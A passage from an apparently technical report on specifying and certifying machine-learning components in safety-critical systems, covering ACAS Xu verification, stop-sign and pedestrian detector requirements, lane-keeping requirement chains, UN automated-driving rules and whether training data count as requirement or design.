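The system cannot reach an unsafe state, because it would have to cross $B = 0$ in the direction that the third condition rules out. Tuncali and colleagues used this method to prove that a simulated car steered by a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, stays within a safe distance of its path. The method worked for networks with 1,000 units, but the proof assumes a constant speed, a straight path and a simple model of the car's motion.

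Clavière and colleagues applied closed-loop verification to ACAS Xu. In their model, the two aircraft fly at the same height, and the intruder keeps a straight course at 600 feet per second. The drone flies at 700 feet per second and detects the intruder at 8,000 feet. The aircraft collide if they come within 500 feet of each other. The researchers divided the possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 small boxes. For each box, they calculated a region containing every position the aircraft could reach in the next second, then every advisory the networks could give for that region. They repeated these steps until the intruder had left the drone's sensor range. If they could not prove a box safe, they divided it into eight and tried again, up to twice.

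After about 12 days of computing, the verification had proved that the drone avoids a collision from 90.3% of the starting states. The proved share was about 75% when the intruder approached from the left or right, and between 85% and 100% when it approached from other directions.

Some of the other 9.7% may be safe, because the calculated regions are larger than the true ones and the method can fail to prove that a safe encounter is safe. In other cases, the networks may give bad advice. Some encounters cannot be resolved by any advice. If the drone detects an intruder exactly head-on at 8,000 feet, the two aircraft pass each other about 6.2 seconds later. The first advice takes effect after one second, and a strong turn held for the remaining time moves the drone about 490 feet sideways, which is just inside the collision circle. Better training would not help, because the drone needs a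 longer-range sensor, a lower speed or a sharper turn.

Clavière and colleagues' point about incomplete specifications does not apply to ACAS Xu, because the table specifies an output for every state. Their argument that engineers cannot refine system requirements down to the network is therefore too strong here. Engineers can write the lower-level requirement, but the trained network does not meet it exactly, as the 2.4 million disagreements show.

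Closed-loop verification puts the trained network itself in place of the specification $S$ in Zave and Jackson's formula. The requirement is still separate from the design, since avoiding a collision means the same for any controller. But suppliers have no specification to build to, and engineers must repeat the proof whenever they retrain the network.

### When the networks and the table disagree

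Another way to deal with the disagreements is to keep part of the table. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposes a hybrid design that uses the networks where they agree with the table and falls back on the table, a conventional component, where they do not. The networks can therefore be wrong in some regions without affecting the drone.

Whether this saves enough memory depends on how much of the table the engineers must keep. Storing 2.02% of a 2.4-gigabyte table takes about 48 megabytes, well under the 120-megabyte limit. If the networks disagreed with the table in more than about 5% of states, the hybrid would no longer fit. The hybrid would need more memory than this estimate, because the system also needs an index of the stored regions and may have to store a whole region because of a few disagreements.

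The hybrid restores the separation between requirement and design. The specification requires the system to give the same advice as the table, and the finished system meets it regardless of how well training went. Poor training only makes the stored part larger. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* gives reusable argument patterns for showing that such a system complies with a planned aviation standard, and applies them to ACAS Xu.

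But the hybrid can be no safer than the table, which is itself a design. People chose the penalties, the model of how aircraft move and the spacing of the grid, and the table's advice depends on all three. In the earlier example, changing the penalty for an alert from 5 to 1 changed the advice, although the requirement to avoid collisions stayed the same. An optimisation procedure produced the table's 600 million scores, just as another produced the networks' weights. The table is still easier to review, because each score has a definite meaning within the model and an engineer can recalculate it.

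A network that copied the table perfectly would also copy its faults. It would have the same 147 near collisions per million simulated encounters and, if the researchers had not updated the table, the old table's problem with split alerts. The table therefore needs its own safety argument. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) determined the relative positions and motions for which the advice from the large-aircraft version of ACAS X is safe under stated assumptions.

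Networks that disagree with the table can even make the drone safer. Julian and colleagues show one simulated encounter in which the networks alerted the drone seven seconds before the table would have, and another in which they advised turning the opposite way. In both encounters, the drone avoided a near collision when it followed the networks but not when it followed the table. The researchers suggest that the networks interpolate smoothly between grid points, whereas the table uses the nearest one. A hybrid that always fell back on the table could lose improvements like these.

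That is not a good reason to trust the networks whenever they disagree with the table, because the first set of 45 also disagreed with it and had more near collisions. To tell whether a disagreement is helpful or harmful, engineers have to check the closed-loop behavior against the requirement on the distance between the aircraft. Agreement with the table is useful mainly because engineers can check it with little effort and because it lets them reuse whatever evidence they already have for the table.

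### A cruise-level adviser that went to the FAA

In 2018, Julian and colleagues wrote that no one had yet used neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, has since taken a much less critical network through the FAA's process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best cruising altitudes for an airliner, uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs a lot of computing power.

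Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that Collins deliberately chose a low-stakes function. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, and the function has assurance level D, the lowest level that still carries safety objectives. Collins gave the FAA the network's structure and operational design domain, its training data and training process, and test results showing that it met its requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance, a method of showing that the function satisfies the existing rules, and recorded it in an approved FAA document called an issue paper. The FAA did not relax its demands on the network even though it was only one component of a larger piece of software.

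Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account. It is good evidence that existing rules can accommodate a learned component at level D, but we can infer little from it about a collision adviser, for which the FAA would expect far stronger evidence. Recommending an altitude is also easier to specify than advising on collisions. If the original algorithm recommends 36,000 feet and the network recommends 35,800, the difference hardly matters, so engineers can require the network to stay within a stated tolerance of the algorithm. Such a requirement doesn't work for a collision adviser when left and right turns have nearly equal scores, because a tiny error in a score can reverse the turn.

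## Requirements for learned perception, where no full specification exists

The ACAS Xu networks and the cruise-level network each copied an algorithm that engineers could consult for the right answer. No such algorithm exists for finding pedestrians in camera images. Engineers use learning for this task because nobody knows how to write the rules, which is also why nobody can fully specify the component.

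In the four-variable model, the missing statement is IN, the relation between the world and the data that reach the software. For a camera, IN would have to cover every image the camera could produce of a street with a pedestrian in the car's path. One high-definition frame holds about 6.2 million numbers, three for each of its 1,920 × 1,080 pixels. If the pedestrian takes a step or a cloud covers the sun, many of those numbers change, although she is still in the path. A life-size poster of a pedestrian may produce much the same numbers as a real pedestrian.

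*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) calls "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept. Most people would apply the word to a man walking across the road, but they might disagree about a child on a scooter or a worker leaning out of a van. Developers supply labelled examples instead of a definition, but people do not label consistently. In one experiment the paper cites, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and their second labels were on average only 81% consistent with their first. The figure for street scenes may be quite different, since a web page is often harder to classify than a person.

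Engineers can still write a *partial specification*. Shahbeigi and Hawkins give the example of describing a pedestrian as a moving wireframe of limbs and joints. Engineers might also state that a pedestrian cannot be five metres tall, or move 20 metres between one frame and the next. Statements like these expose some errors, but a detector that never reported anybody would satisfy them all. Engineers therefore add a *performance* requirement, which sets how often the component must be right, and a *robustness* requirement, which lists the conditions under which that performance must hold.

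### From a hazard to a requirement on the component

The University of York's method for deriving these statements is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages:

1. Define the component's role and the safety requirements it must meet.
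2. Translate those into requirements that a machine-learning developer can use.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train candidate models and choose one.
5. Verify the chosen model on separate data.
6. Install it and check that the whole system still meets its safety requirements.

At each stage, the engineers add to a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe to operate in a given setting. If they find a problem at any stage, they may have to return to an earlier one.

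The requirements set in the first stage do not mention any machine-learning technology or metric, which keeps them separate from the design. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that could miss a stop sign and enter a junction at speed. The engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then divide that number by the number of signs the car will meet in the same distance. If the limit were one miss per 1,000 miles and the car met 200 signs in that distance, it could miss no more than one sign in 200.

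The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the engineers also work out how many detections the car needs before it can respond, and how far from the sign it must start to brake. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements:

| Requirement | What the detector must do |
|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres |
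| SR2 | Report a stop sign where none exists with a probability below 1% in each frame |
| SR3 | Place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |

None of these requirements mentions a neural network, but their numbers depend on the design of the rest of the car. At ten frames a second, SR2 allows a phantom stop sign every ten seconds on average. That is tolerable only if a later part of the software discards any sign that appears in only one frame. If another supplier's version of that part reacted to every detection, the engineers would have to rewrite SR2.

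A detector can also meet SR1 despite a dangerous fault, depending on how testers apply the requirement. Suppose it detects 19 of 20 signs in every frame where they appear but never detects the twentieth, perhaps because that sign has faded. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, the detector succeeds in 95% of frames. It passes if the testers pool all the frames but fails if they apply the 95% threshold to each sign.

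### Translating metres into machine-learning metrics

ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies it to the same stop-sign detector. He treats the network's errors as functional insufficiencies and leaves hardware faults to ISO 26262.

The network draws boxes around objects in an image, so its developers cannot directly test whether it places a sign within 1.2 metres. Hawkins replaces the three requirements with two that they can test:

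- MLR1: the mean average precision for detecting a stop sign must be at least 0.90.
- MLR2: the detector must meet MLR1 over a stated range of weather, lighting and sign conditions.

To calculate mean average precision, testers first check whether each predicted box overlaps the true box enough. They measure the overlap by *intersection over union*, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They then calculate *precision*, the share of reported signs that are real, and *recall*, the share of real signs that the detector reports. Reporting more doubtful objects usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under a graph of precision against recall, and mean average precision is the mean of these areas across object classes.

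Meeting MLR1 does not guarantee meeting SR1. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the stop signs in the test frames and never reports a false one. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9, so its average precision is 0.90 and it meets MLR1. But it misses 10% of the signs, twice as many as SR1 allows.

MLR1 does not guarantee SR3 either. Suppose the predicted box lies inside the true box and is 10% too narrow and 10% too short. The intersection over union is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which would pass most tests. If the car estimates distance from the size of the box, it will place the sign about 11% too far away. That error is 1.1 metres for a sign 10 metres away, which is within the limit, but almost 9 metres for a sign 80 metres away.

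Hawkins asks developers to justify the threshold by showing that a box poor enough to violate the precision requirement also violates the distance requirement. The safety argument depends on the reverse, that any box violating the distance requirement also counts against the detector's score. The example is a good guide to the order of the work, but 0.90 should not be taken as a safe value.

MLR2 lists four levels of rain, four of fog, four glare settings, three levels of ambient light, three degrees of obscured sign and three of damaged sign. That makes

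$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728$$

combinations, and one of Hawkins's data requirements asks for samples of every viable one. His dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, or about 1,200 per class. Even if the developers excluded a quarter of the combinations as impossible, there would be fewer images of stop signs than combinations. They fill some of the gaps with artificial rain, fog and glare, which is useful only if the network responds to these as it would to real weather.

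Testing every combination thoroughly would take far more data. By the 95% rule used earlier for flight hours, testers need 300 images without a miss to show that the miss rate in one combination is below 1%. For all 1,728 combinations, they would need about 518,000 images of stop signs.

Hawkins reports a test in which the chosen model kept its mean average precision above 0.9 until the artificial haze setting reached 0.5. If a component meets its requirements in only part of its domain, ISO/PAS 8800 instructs the developers to tell the team responsible for the surrounding system. That team might limit the car's speed in thick fog or add a radar. The requirements on the rest of the car then depend on how well the trained component performs.

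### Human perception as the reference

Hawkins wants the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. A haze setting of 0.5 means little by this standard until someone measures how well people do with the same images.

Boyue Caroline Hu and colleagues have proposed making this comparison with the rule that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either. To apply the rule, researchers show people increasingly hazy images and find the level of haze at which their answers start to get worse. The network must maintain its performance up to at least that level. If people recognised stop signs as reliably at a haze setting of 0.6 as in clear air, a network whose performance dropped at 0.5 would fail. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe similar work on geometric changes to images.

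With this approach, nobody has to define a stop sign or a pedestrian in pixels. It also leaves the design open, because what people can see in an image does not depend on which network the developers train. But the rule covers only changes to images, so developers still need a performance requirement for the original images. A person at a screen may also do better or worse than a driver, who sees a moving scene and has other things to attend to.

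Human performance may also be too low a standard. Drivers see poorly at night, and a car with a thermal camera could detect pedestrians that no driver would notice. If such a camera were affordable, the British principle of reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable would be a reason to fit it, even in a car that already matched a human driver.

### Why a miss rate per frame is not enough

A pedestrian detector shows how much the required accuracy depends on the network itself. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. It begins to brake 0.5 seconds after detecting a person in its path and slows at 7 m/s². To stop, it needs

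$$13.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 6.9 + 13.8 \approx 21\ \text{metres}$$

If the pedestrian comes into view 40 metres ahead, the car must detect her within the next 19 metres. It covers that distance in about 1.4 seconds, so a camera running at ten frames a second gives the network 13 frames.

Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the errors are independent, it misses her in all 13 frames with probability 10⁻¹³, which is negligible. If the errors are fully correlated, a network that misses her in the first frame misses her in every frame, and the car hits one pedestrian in ten.

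Real networks probably lie somewhere between. One simple model assumes that there are some pedestrians the network never detects, perhaps because of their clothing, and that it misses the others independently from frame to frame. All four networks in this table miss a pedestrian in 10% of frames overall:

| Share of pedestrians the network never detects | Miss rate per frame for the others | Probability of missing a pedestrian in all 13 frames |
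|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.9% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.1% | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 0% | 1 in 10 |

Suppose the engineers want the car to miss no more than one pedestrian in 10,000. If errors were independent across the 13 frames, they could allow the network to miss a pedestrian in 49% of frames, because $0.49^{13}$ is about 10⁻⁴. If errors were fully correlated, they could allow only 0.01%. The correlation depends on the trained weights, and retraining can change it, so the engineers cannot set the right miss rate per frame until they know the network that must meet it.

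They can avoid this by writing the requirement for a whole encounter: "the detector must report a pedestrian in the car's path at least 21 metres ahead in all but 1 of 10,000 encounters." This requirement applies to any network, however its errors are correlated. But testers then need video of complete encounters instead of separate photographs, and by the 95% rule they need 30,000 encounters without a miss.

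### A chain of requirements for lane keeping

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, tried to connect a vehicle's safety objective to the accuracy of a network. Their car keeps to the centre of its lane on an American highway. A network finds the lane markings in each frame, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre, and a controller steers. These are the main requirements:

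| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Keep the error in the car's sideways position from exceeding 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | Extrapolate from earlier detections for no more than 0.94 seconds |
| Network | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, and a mean squared error below "0.66 m" for correct detections |

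The car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane 3.7 metres, so a centred car has 0.95 metres to spare on each side. A perception error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres for other errors, such as imprecise steering. The researchers treat 0.94 seconds as 94 frames, which implies 100 frames a second, so 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which a car at 31 m/s covers 44 metres.

To get from perception to the network, the researchers needed to assume how errors follow one another. They limit the probability of 143 errors in a row to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If errors were independent, the network could be wrong in 86% of frames, because $0.86^{143}$ is below that limit. The researchers assume instead that errors tend to persist, and they use a growth factor of 1.05 per frame. Their result follows from this formula, in which $p$ is the probability of an error in the first frame:

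$$\prod_{i=0}^{142} \left(1.05^{\,i}\, p\right) \le 6 \times 10^{-10} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le 0.027$$

The network may then be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames, so its accuracy must be at least 0.973. Changing one assumption about correlation has made the requirement about 30 times stricter.

Neither figure is reliable. The factor of 1.05 is an assumption, not a measurement from the network. Starting from 0.027, the formula also gives an error probability above 1 by the 76th frame, which is impossible. Capping the probability at 1 from there on raises the limit on $p$ to about 24%.

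The researchers finally chose an accuracy of 0.889, which allows errors in 11% of frames. They say they weighed the stricter figure against protection from other parts of the system and against test results, but they do not show how they arrived at 0.889. They kept the 2.7% limit for recall and precision, so the network's requirements use two different error rates.

The limit on mean squared error has a simpler problem with its units. Squaring an error in metres gives square metres, so the limit should presumably be 0.66 m². A typical error could then be as large as $\sqrt{0.66}$, or 0.81 metres, which is more than the perception requirement allows. To keep the typical error below 0.66 metres, the limit would have to be 0.44 m².

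Most of these problems are easy to correct, and readers can find them because Shahbeigi and colleagues published the chain of requirements. But a table linking each requirement to the one above does not show that meeting the lower one is enough to meet the higher one. Someone still has to check that, as with the incubator.

Shahbeigi and colleagues also recognise that a percentage cannot cover every failure. If the network always fails on a particular kind of road marking, the error will last as long as the marking does. They require developers to eliminate such failures and to repeat the safety process whenever testing reveals a reproducible one. Taken literally, this rule is too strict for a network with frozen weights, because every error on a recorded image is reproducible. Developers could apply it only to errors that last long enough to endanger the car, but they would then need to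 define how long that is.

### Average accuracy and the consequences of a miss

A measured accuracy depends on the test images as well as the network. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) took ordinary test sets for a stop-sign recogniser and a network that finds railway tracks, and added images chosen to expose weaknesses, such as unusual combinations of conditions. The measured performance of both fell, although neither network had changed. A threshold such as 0.90 therefore has a fixed meaning only if the engineers also specify what the test set must contain.

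Shahbeigi and colleagues deal with this by dividing the operational design domain into *partial operational domains*. They might set performance requirements for sunny weather first, then add rain, and continue until the partial domains together cover every condition relevant to the network. This stops a good average from hiding poor performance in one condition, as in the earlier low-sun example, but only if the engineers think to name that condition.

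Even a complete list of conditions leaves out how much each error matters. Shahbeigi and colleagues contrast a missed pedestrian on the pavement, who may be in no danger from the car, with one in its path. Suppose two detectors each encounter 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 are in the car's path:

| | Misses on the pavement | Misses in the car's path | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 40 | 10 | 99.5% |
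| Detector B | 149 | 1 | 98.5% |

Detector A has better recall, but it misses ten times as many of the people the car could hit, so a requirement on recall alone would favour the more dangerous detector.

The same applies to errors about lane markings. Shahbeigi and colleagues consider it more dangerous to detect a marking too close to the car than too far away, because the car may swerve. Engineers can give more weight to the dangerous errors or set separate limits for them. Either way, they need to know what the rest of the car will do. For example, what counts as "in the car's path" depends on the planner, so a person on the pavement matters a great deal if the car is about to turn into a driveway.

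### When one network does the whole job

All these component requirements can be checked only if the system has the component they describe. In a conventional self-driving car, the perception software passes a list of objects to the planner, and engineers can check that list against SR1. An *end-to-end* system uses one network, or several trained together, to turn sensor data into a driving plan. If it produces no list of objects, testers can't measure whether it detects stop signs in 95% of frames, only whether the car stops.

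Some end-to-end designs keep intermediate outputs that engineers can test against component requirements. UniAD, a research system published in 2023, trains all its stages together to produce a good plan, but it also outputs tracked objects, a lane map and predictions of how other road users will move. Correct intermediate outputs do not guarantee a safe plan, because the stages also pass each other internal numbers with no stated meaning. The network might list a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path that hits the pedestrian. To rule this out, engineers would have to make the planner rely only on the list, which would bring back the conventional interface.

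Requirements may also fall behind such changes in design. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers who work on automotive perception. They report that companies often change the architecture before revising the formal requirements, so old requirements can contradict a newer end-to-end system. The interviews are good evidence that documents lag behind retrained models and new sensors, but weaker evidence about end-to-end driving, because the supporting quotation is about "evolving architectures" in general.

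Requirements on the whole vehicle still apply after the change. The earlier STPA constraint on braking for a person in the car's path, for example, does not refer to an object list. Testing it is in some ways more direct than testing a detector, because it checks whether the car stops, which is what people care about. But the engineers can no longer divide the work. If the car fails to stop, they may not be able to tell whether it missed the pedestrian or detected her and planned badly.

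### What the United Nations rules require of the vehicle

Regulators have also written their newest rules for the whole vehicle. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global regulations on fully automated driving. There are two versions because countries belong to two treaties. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in the 1958 agreement will accept one another's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

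The version for the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the draft from the agreement's administrative committee on 28 July and will consider it adopted unless enough countries object within six months. An official of the working group expects it to take effect in January 2027. Countries in the 1998 agreement must put the rules into their own law. China is already preparing mandatory standards that add more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

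The manufacturer must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists accompanying duties, including audited safety management, credible testing, monitoring in service and recording safety data. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that the draft required a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence. None of these requirements prescribes a list of objects or a particular kind of network. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the approach "technology neutral".

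The rules also require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but manufacturers can interpret this standard in different ways. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal that each manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies this level of safety. The proposal allows approaches based on a reference driver and others based on behaviour.

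Engineers can use a reference driver to set a time limit for perception. Suppose the reference driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the car brakes equally hard and needs 0.5 seconds between detection and braking, it must detect a pedestrian within the remaining 0.5 seconds to match the driver. That is five frames at 10 frames per second. With a driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds, the limit would be two frames. The vehicle-level rule leaves the design open, but the requirement on the detector depends heavily on which driver the manufacturer chooses. A behaviour-based approach might require the car to slow down beside parked vans, as a careful driver would, which gives the detector more time.

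The rules contain no single numerical pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, identifies the safety case as the central part of the draft. Approval authorities will therefore have to judge arguments that may differ between manufacturers.

For an end-to-end system, those arguments will be hard to support with driving data alone. To demonstrate the lane-keeping objective of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, a manufacturer would need about 300 million hours without a failure. According to The Korea Herald, private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States had a combined 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If all of them ran the same software for 12 hours a day, they would need more than eight years to accumulate those hours, and the manufacturer could not retrain the network in the meantime.

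## Whether training data count as requirement or design

When nobody can write a full specification for a perception network, its labelled images are the most detailed record of what the developers want it to do. Assessors have to decide whether these images are a requirement or part of the design. If they are a requirement, somebody must check that they are correct and complete. If they are part of the design, the developers may add, drop or repeat images as they like, provided the finished network does its job. The question matters most in aviation, where the software standard DO-178C gives requirements, design and code each a fixed place.

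### How avionics software traces to its requirements

DO-178C has two tiers of software requirement. A *high-level requirement* describes what the software must do as seen from outside. A *low-level requirement* is detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from it without further information. The collision adviser's alert might pass through the tiers like this:

| Tier | Content |
|---|---|
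| High-level requirement | Raise an alert when two approaching aircraft are less than 25 seconds apart |
| Low-level requirement | If the closing speed is above zero and the distance divided by the closing speed is below 25 seconds, set the alert to "on"; otherwise set it to "off" |
| Source code | if v > 0 and d / v < 25 then alert = on, else alert = off |
| Tests | 6 nautical miles at 900 knots (24 seconds): on. 6.5 nautical miles at 900 knots (26 seconds): off. Aircraft flying apart: off |

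The testers take their tests and the expected results from the requirements, not the code. They then measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that those tests executed. Suppose a programmer added a line that silences the alert when the aircraft's identification number is zero, for convenience in the laboratory. No requirement mentions the number, so none of the tests uses zero, and the measurement shows that the line never ran. The engineers must then find out whether they forgot a test, forgot a requirement, or have code that should not be there. Here the line should not be there, so they delete it.

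DO-178C treats low-level requirements as a product of the design process. Whoever wrote the high-level requirement sees them as design decisions, while the programmer sees them as requirements. The standard therefore already has a category for things that are both requirement and design, and the training data might belong in it.

### Where the links break for a network

Engineers can still write a high-level requirement for a network, test it, and trace the code that runs the network, which may be a few dozen lines that multiply, add and apply a fixed function. But the same code could run a pedestrian detector or a collision adviser, depending on the weights. Engineers cannot trace the weights individually, because each usually contributes to the output for many different inputs.

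Engineers learn almost nothing from structural coverage here, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. The stricter measures are no more informative. Suppose the code uses one "if" statement to switch each unit on or off. In a network of 300 units, almost any input makes some sums positive and others negative, so one test covers both outcomes of that decision, as Level B requires. The decision contains only one condition, so the same test also meets the stricter rule for Level A.

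This matters because engineers used coverage to find functions that nobody had asked for. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. In a conventional program, that rule would be a line of code that traced to no requirement, and a reviewer would remove it. A network has no separate line for the rule, so engineers have to look for it by other means, such as changing the backgrounds of test images and checking whether the answers change. This method can find the reliance on snow if someone thinks to test for it.

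At Level D, DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor a check of the code against low-level requirements. So a network at that level, such as Collins's cruise-level adviser, largely avoids the broken links, which become a problem from Level C upward.

### The training examples as the specification

The National Academies write that the specification for each learned component "is a set of training examples". They add that this specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every possible input. Safety then depends on the network responding to an input between two training examples with an answer between their labels.

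This is a fair description of how a network learns its behaviour. It fits ACAS Xu well because the table covers the possible encounters densely, but it fits less well when there are fewer examples. Suppose the data for a collision alert contain one encounter at 20 seconds, labelled "alert", and one at 30 seconds, labelled "no alert". The written rule puts the threshold at 25 seconds, but the examples are consistent with any threshold between 20 and 30. At a closing speed of 900 knots, those ten seconds amount to 2.5 nautical miles. The smoothness assumption makes a threshold near the middle plausible, but it is an assumption about the trained network, so engineers have to bring in the design to complete this specification.

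Treating the training examples as the specification also creates a logical problem. Testers judge a component against its specification, so if the examples are the specification, a wrong label is right by definition, and a network that reproduces it is correct. The National Academies do not accept this consequence, since they count missing boxes and incorrect labels among the causes of poor performance. Their formal finding is also more cautious than their sentence about training examples. In it, they call for specifying learned components by the amount of training data and the "dimensions of variability" that the data must exhibit. Those are requirements on the data, and they must come from a source other than the data.

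### Data as the lower-level requirement

Another position treats training data as the equivalent of low-level requirements in DO-178C. The requirement "detect pedestrians" is still written in words, and the labelled images specify it in detail for the training procedure, much as a low-level requirement specifies the alert for a programmer. The data then need their own requirements for which conditions they cover and how people label them.

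Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, argue that labels need separate requirements from the rest of the data. A developer can ask for 10,000 images taken at dusk and still forget to tell the annotators, the people who label them, what to do about a pedestrian's reflection in a window. The researchers build on an earlier template that asks for evidence, acceptance criteria and a link to a goal of the whole system. An entry about reflections might read:

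| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Annotators must label a person's reflection as "reflection", never as "pedestrian" |
| System goal it serves | The car must not brake hard without an obstacle |
| Evidence | Two annotators independently label the same 2,000 images of streets with shop windows |
| Acceptance criterion | They disagree on fewer than 20 images, and an expert settles each disagreement |

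Peng and colleagues also distinguish standard cases, edge cases and exceptions, such as images from outside the operational design domain. They evaluated the method on one automotive case and against a list of 18 known types of annotation error, including wrong classes, badly drawn boxes and ambiguous instructions. This gives some reason to think the template covers the right issues, but the evaluation did not measure whether annotators who use it make fewer mistakes.

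Requirements on the amount of data are derived requirements, meaning that they follow from design decisions, whereas a requirement to cover dusk comes from the world in which the car will drive. The National Academies recommend plotting a learning curve, which shows how accuracy improves as the training set grows, and using it to estimate how much data is needed to reach a target. Suppose a detector errs on 4% of test images after training on 10,000 examples and on 2% after 100,000. If the error keeps halving with every tenfold increase, an error rate of 1% will take a million examples and 0.1% will take about 2 billion. The developers may decide to stop at 1% and add a radar. The number of images they need then depends on the price of a radar, and also on the type of network, since another type would have a different curve.

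Training data differ from low-level requirements in two ways. First, a programmer can write code from a low-level requirement without further information, but someone training a network from a dataset must still choose the layers, the loss function and the length of training. Second, a program should satisfy all its low-level requirements, but a network that reproduces every training label may be worse than one that does not, because it has also learned the mistakes in the labels. Engineers often stop training before that happens.

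### Data as design material

The remaining position keeps the requirement separate from the training data. "Report a pedestrian in the car's path at least 21 metres ahead in all but 1 of 10,000 encounters" mentions no images, so the developers can meet it with any data they like, as a bridge builder can meet a load requirement with different grades of steel. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in a draft aviation standard for machine learning, where engineers verify the datasets and the trained model as outputs of development that must meet specified requirements.

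The effect of repeating training data is a good argument for this view. In the earlier example, low sun occurred in 1% of encounters. If the network performs badly in low sun, its developers can repeat those images until they make up 20% of the training set. This may well change the network's behaviour, whereas repeating a requirement does not change what it requires. The National Academies themselves recommend engineering the training data to reach different levels of accuracy in different scenarios, which amounts to using the data as a design tool.

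EASA's position is that one cannot separate a model's behaviour from its data. A requirement can still leave out the data, just as a bridge's load requirement does not mention steel even though the bridge's strength depends on it.

To check whether the detector meets its requirement, testers need images or video in which somebody has marked the pedestrians. Those labels determine what counts as a miss, so they cannot be only design material. If nobody has specified whether a child on a scooter is a pedestrian, the annotators will decide, and their choice will set what the requirement means.

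The question is easier to answer when engineers consider the parts of "the data" separately. The rule that a child on a scooter counts as a pedestrian is part of the specification, because it determines what the detector must report, whichever network the developers train. The choice of training images and how often each appears are design decisions. The claim that the test images resemble the streets where the car will drive is an environmental assumption, and it can be false even if every label is correct.

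### What happens to one mislabelled image

Suppose a training image shows a road worker in an orange jacket crouching beside a manhole, and the annotator has labelled him "traffic cone". The three positions classify the mistake differently:

| View of the data | What the label is | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The data are the specification | An error in the specification | Someone who asks whether the specification serves its purpose; a test against the data cannot find it |
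| The data are the lower-level requirement | A breach of the labelling rules, or a gap in them if they do not cover crouching people | A reviewer who compares labels with the rules |
| The data are design material | A flaw that matters only if it affects the finished detector | A tester with separate, correctly labelled images of crouching workers |

None of these people is certain to find it. Peng and colleagues give a weekly audit of 10% of the labels as an example of quality control. If the audit samples images at random, it has a 10% chance of including the road worker. If 500 of 50,000 images have wrong labels, the audit will find about 50 of them, which is enough to estimate the error rate well but leaves about 450 uncorrected.

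One wrong label among 50,000 will probably have little effect, but a consistent mistake is dangerous. If the annotators label every crouching worker as a cone, the network learns that rule and can score higher on the test for following it. Suppose the same annotators label a test set of 1,000 objects, ten of which are crouching workers. A network that calls all ten cones and gets everything else right scores 100%, while one that correctly identifies them as people scores 99%, so the developers choose the first.

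To prevent this, the National Academies want the verification team to be separate from the developers and to write its own requirements for the data it collects. They also suggest having several teams write requirements independently and treating good agreement among them as a sign that the requirements are valid. Two teams could still overlook the same thing, but they are less likely to have the same misprint in their labelling guides.

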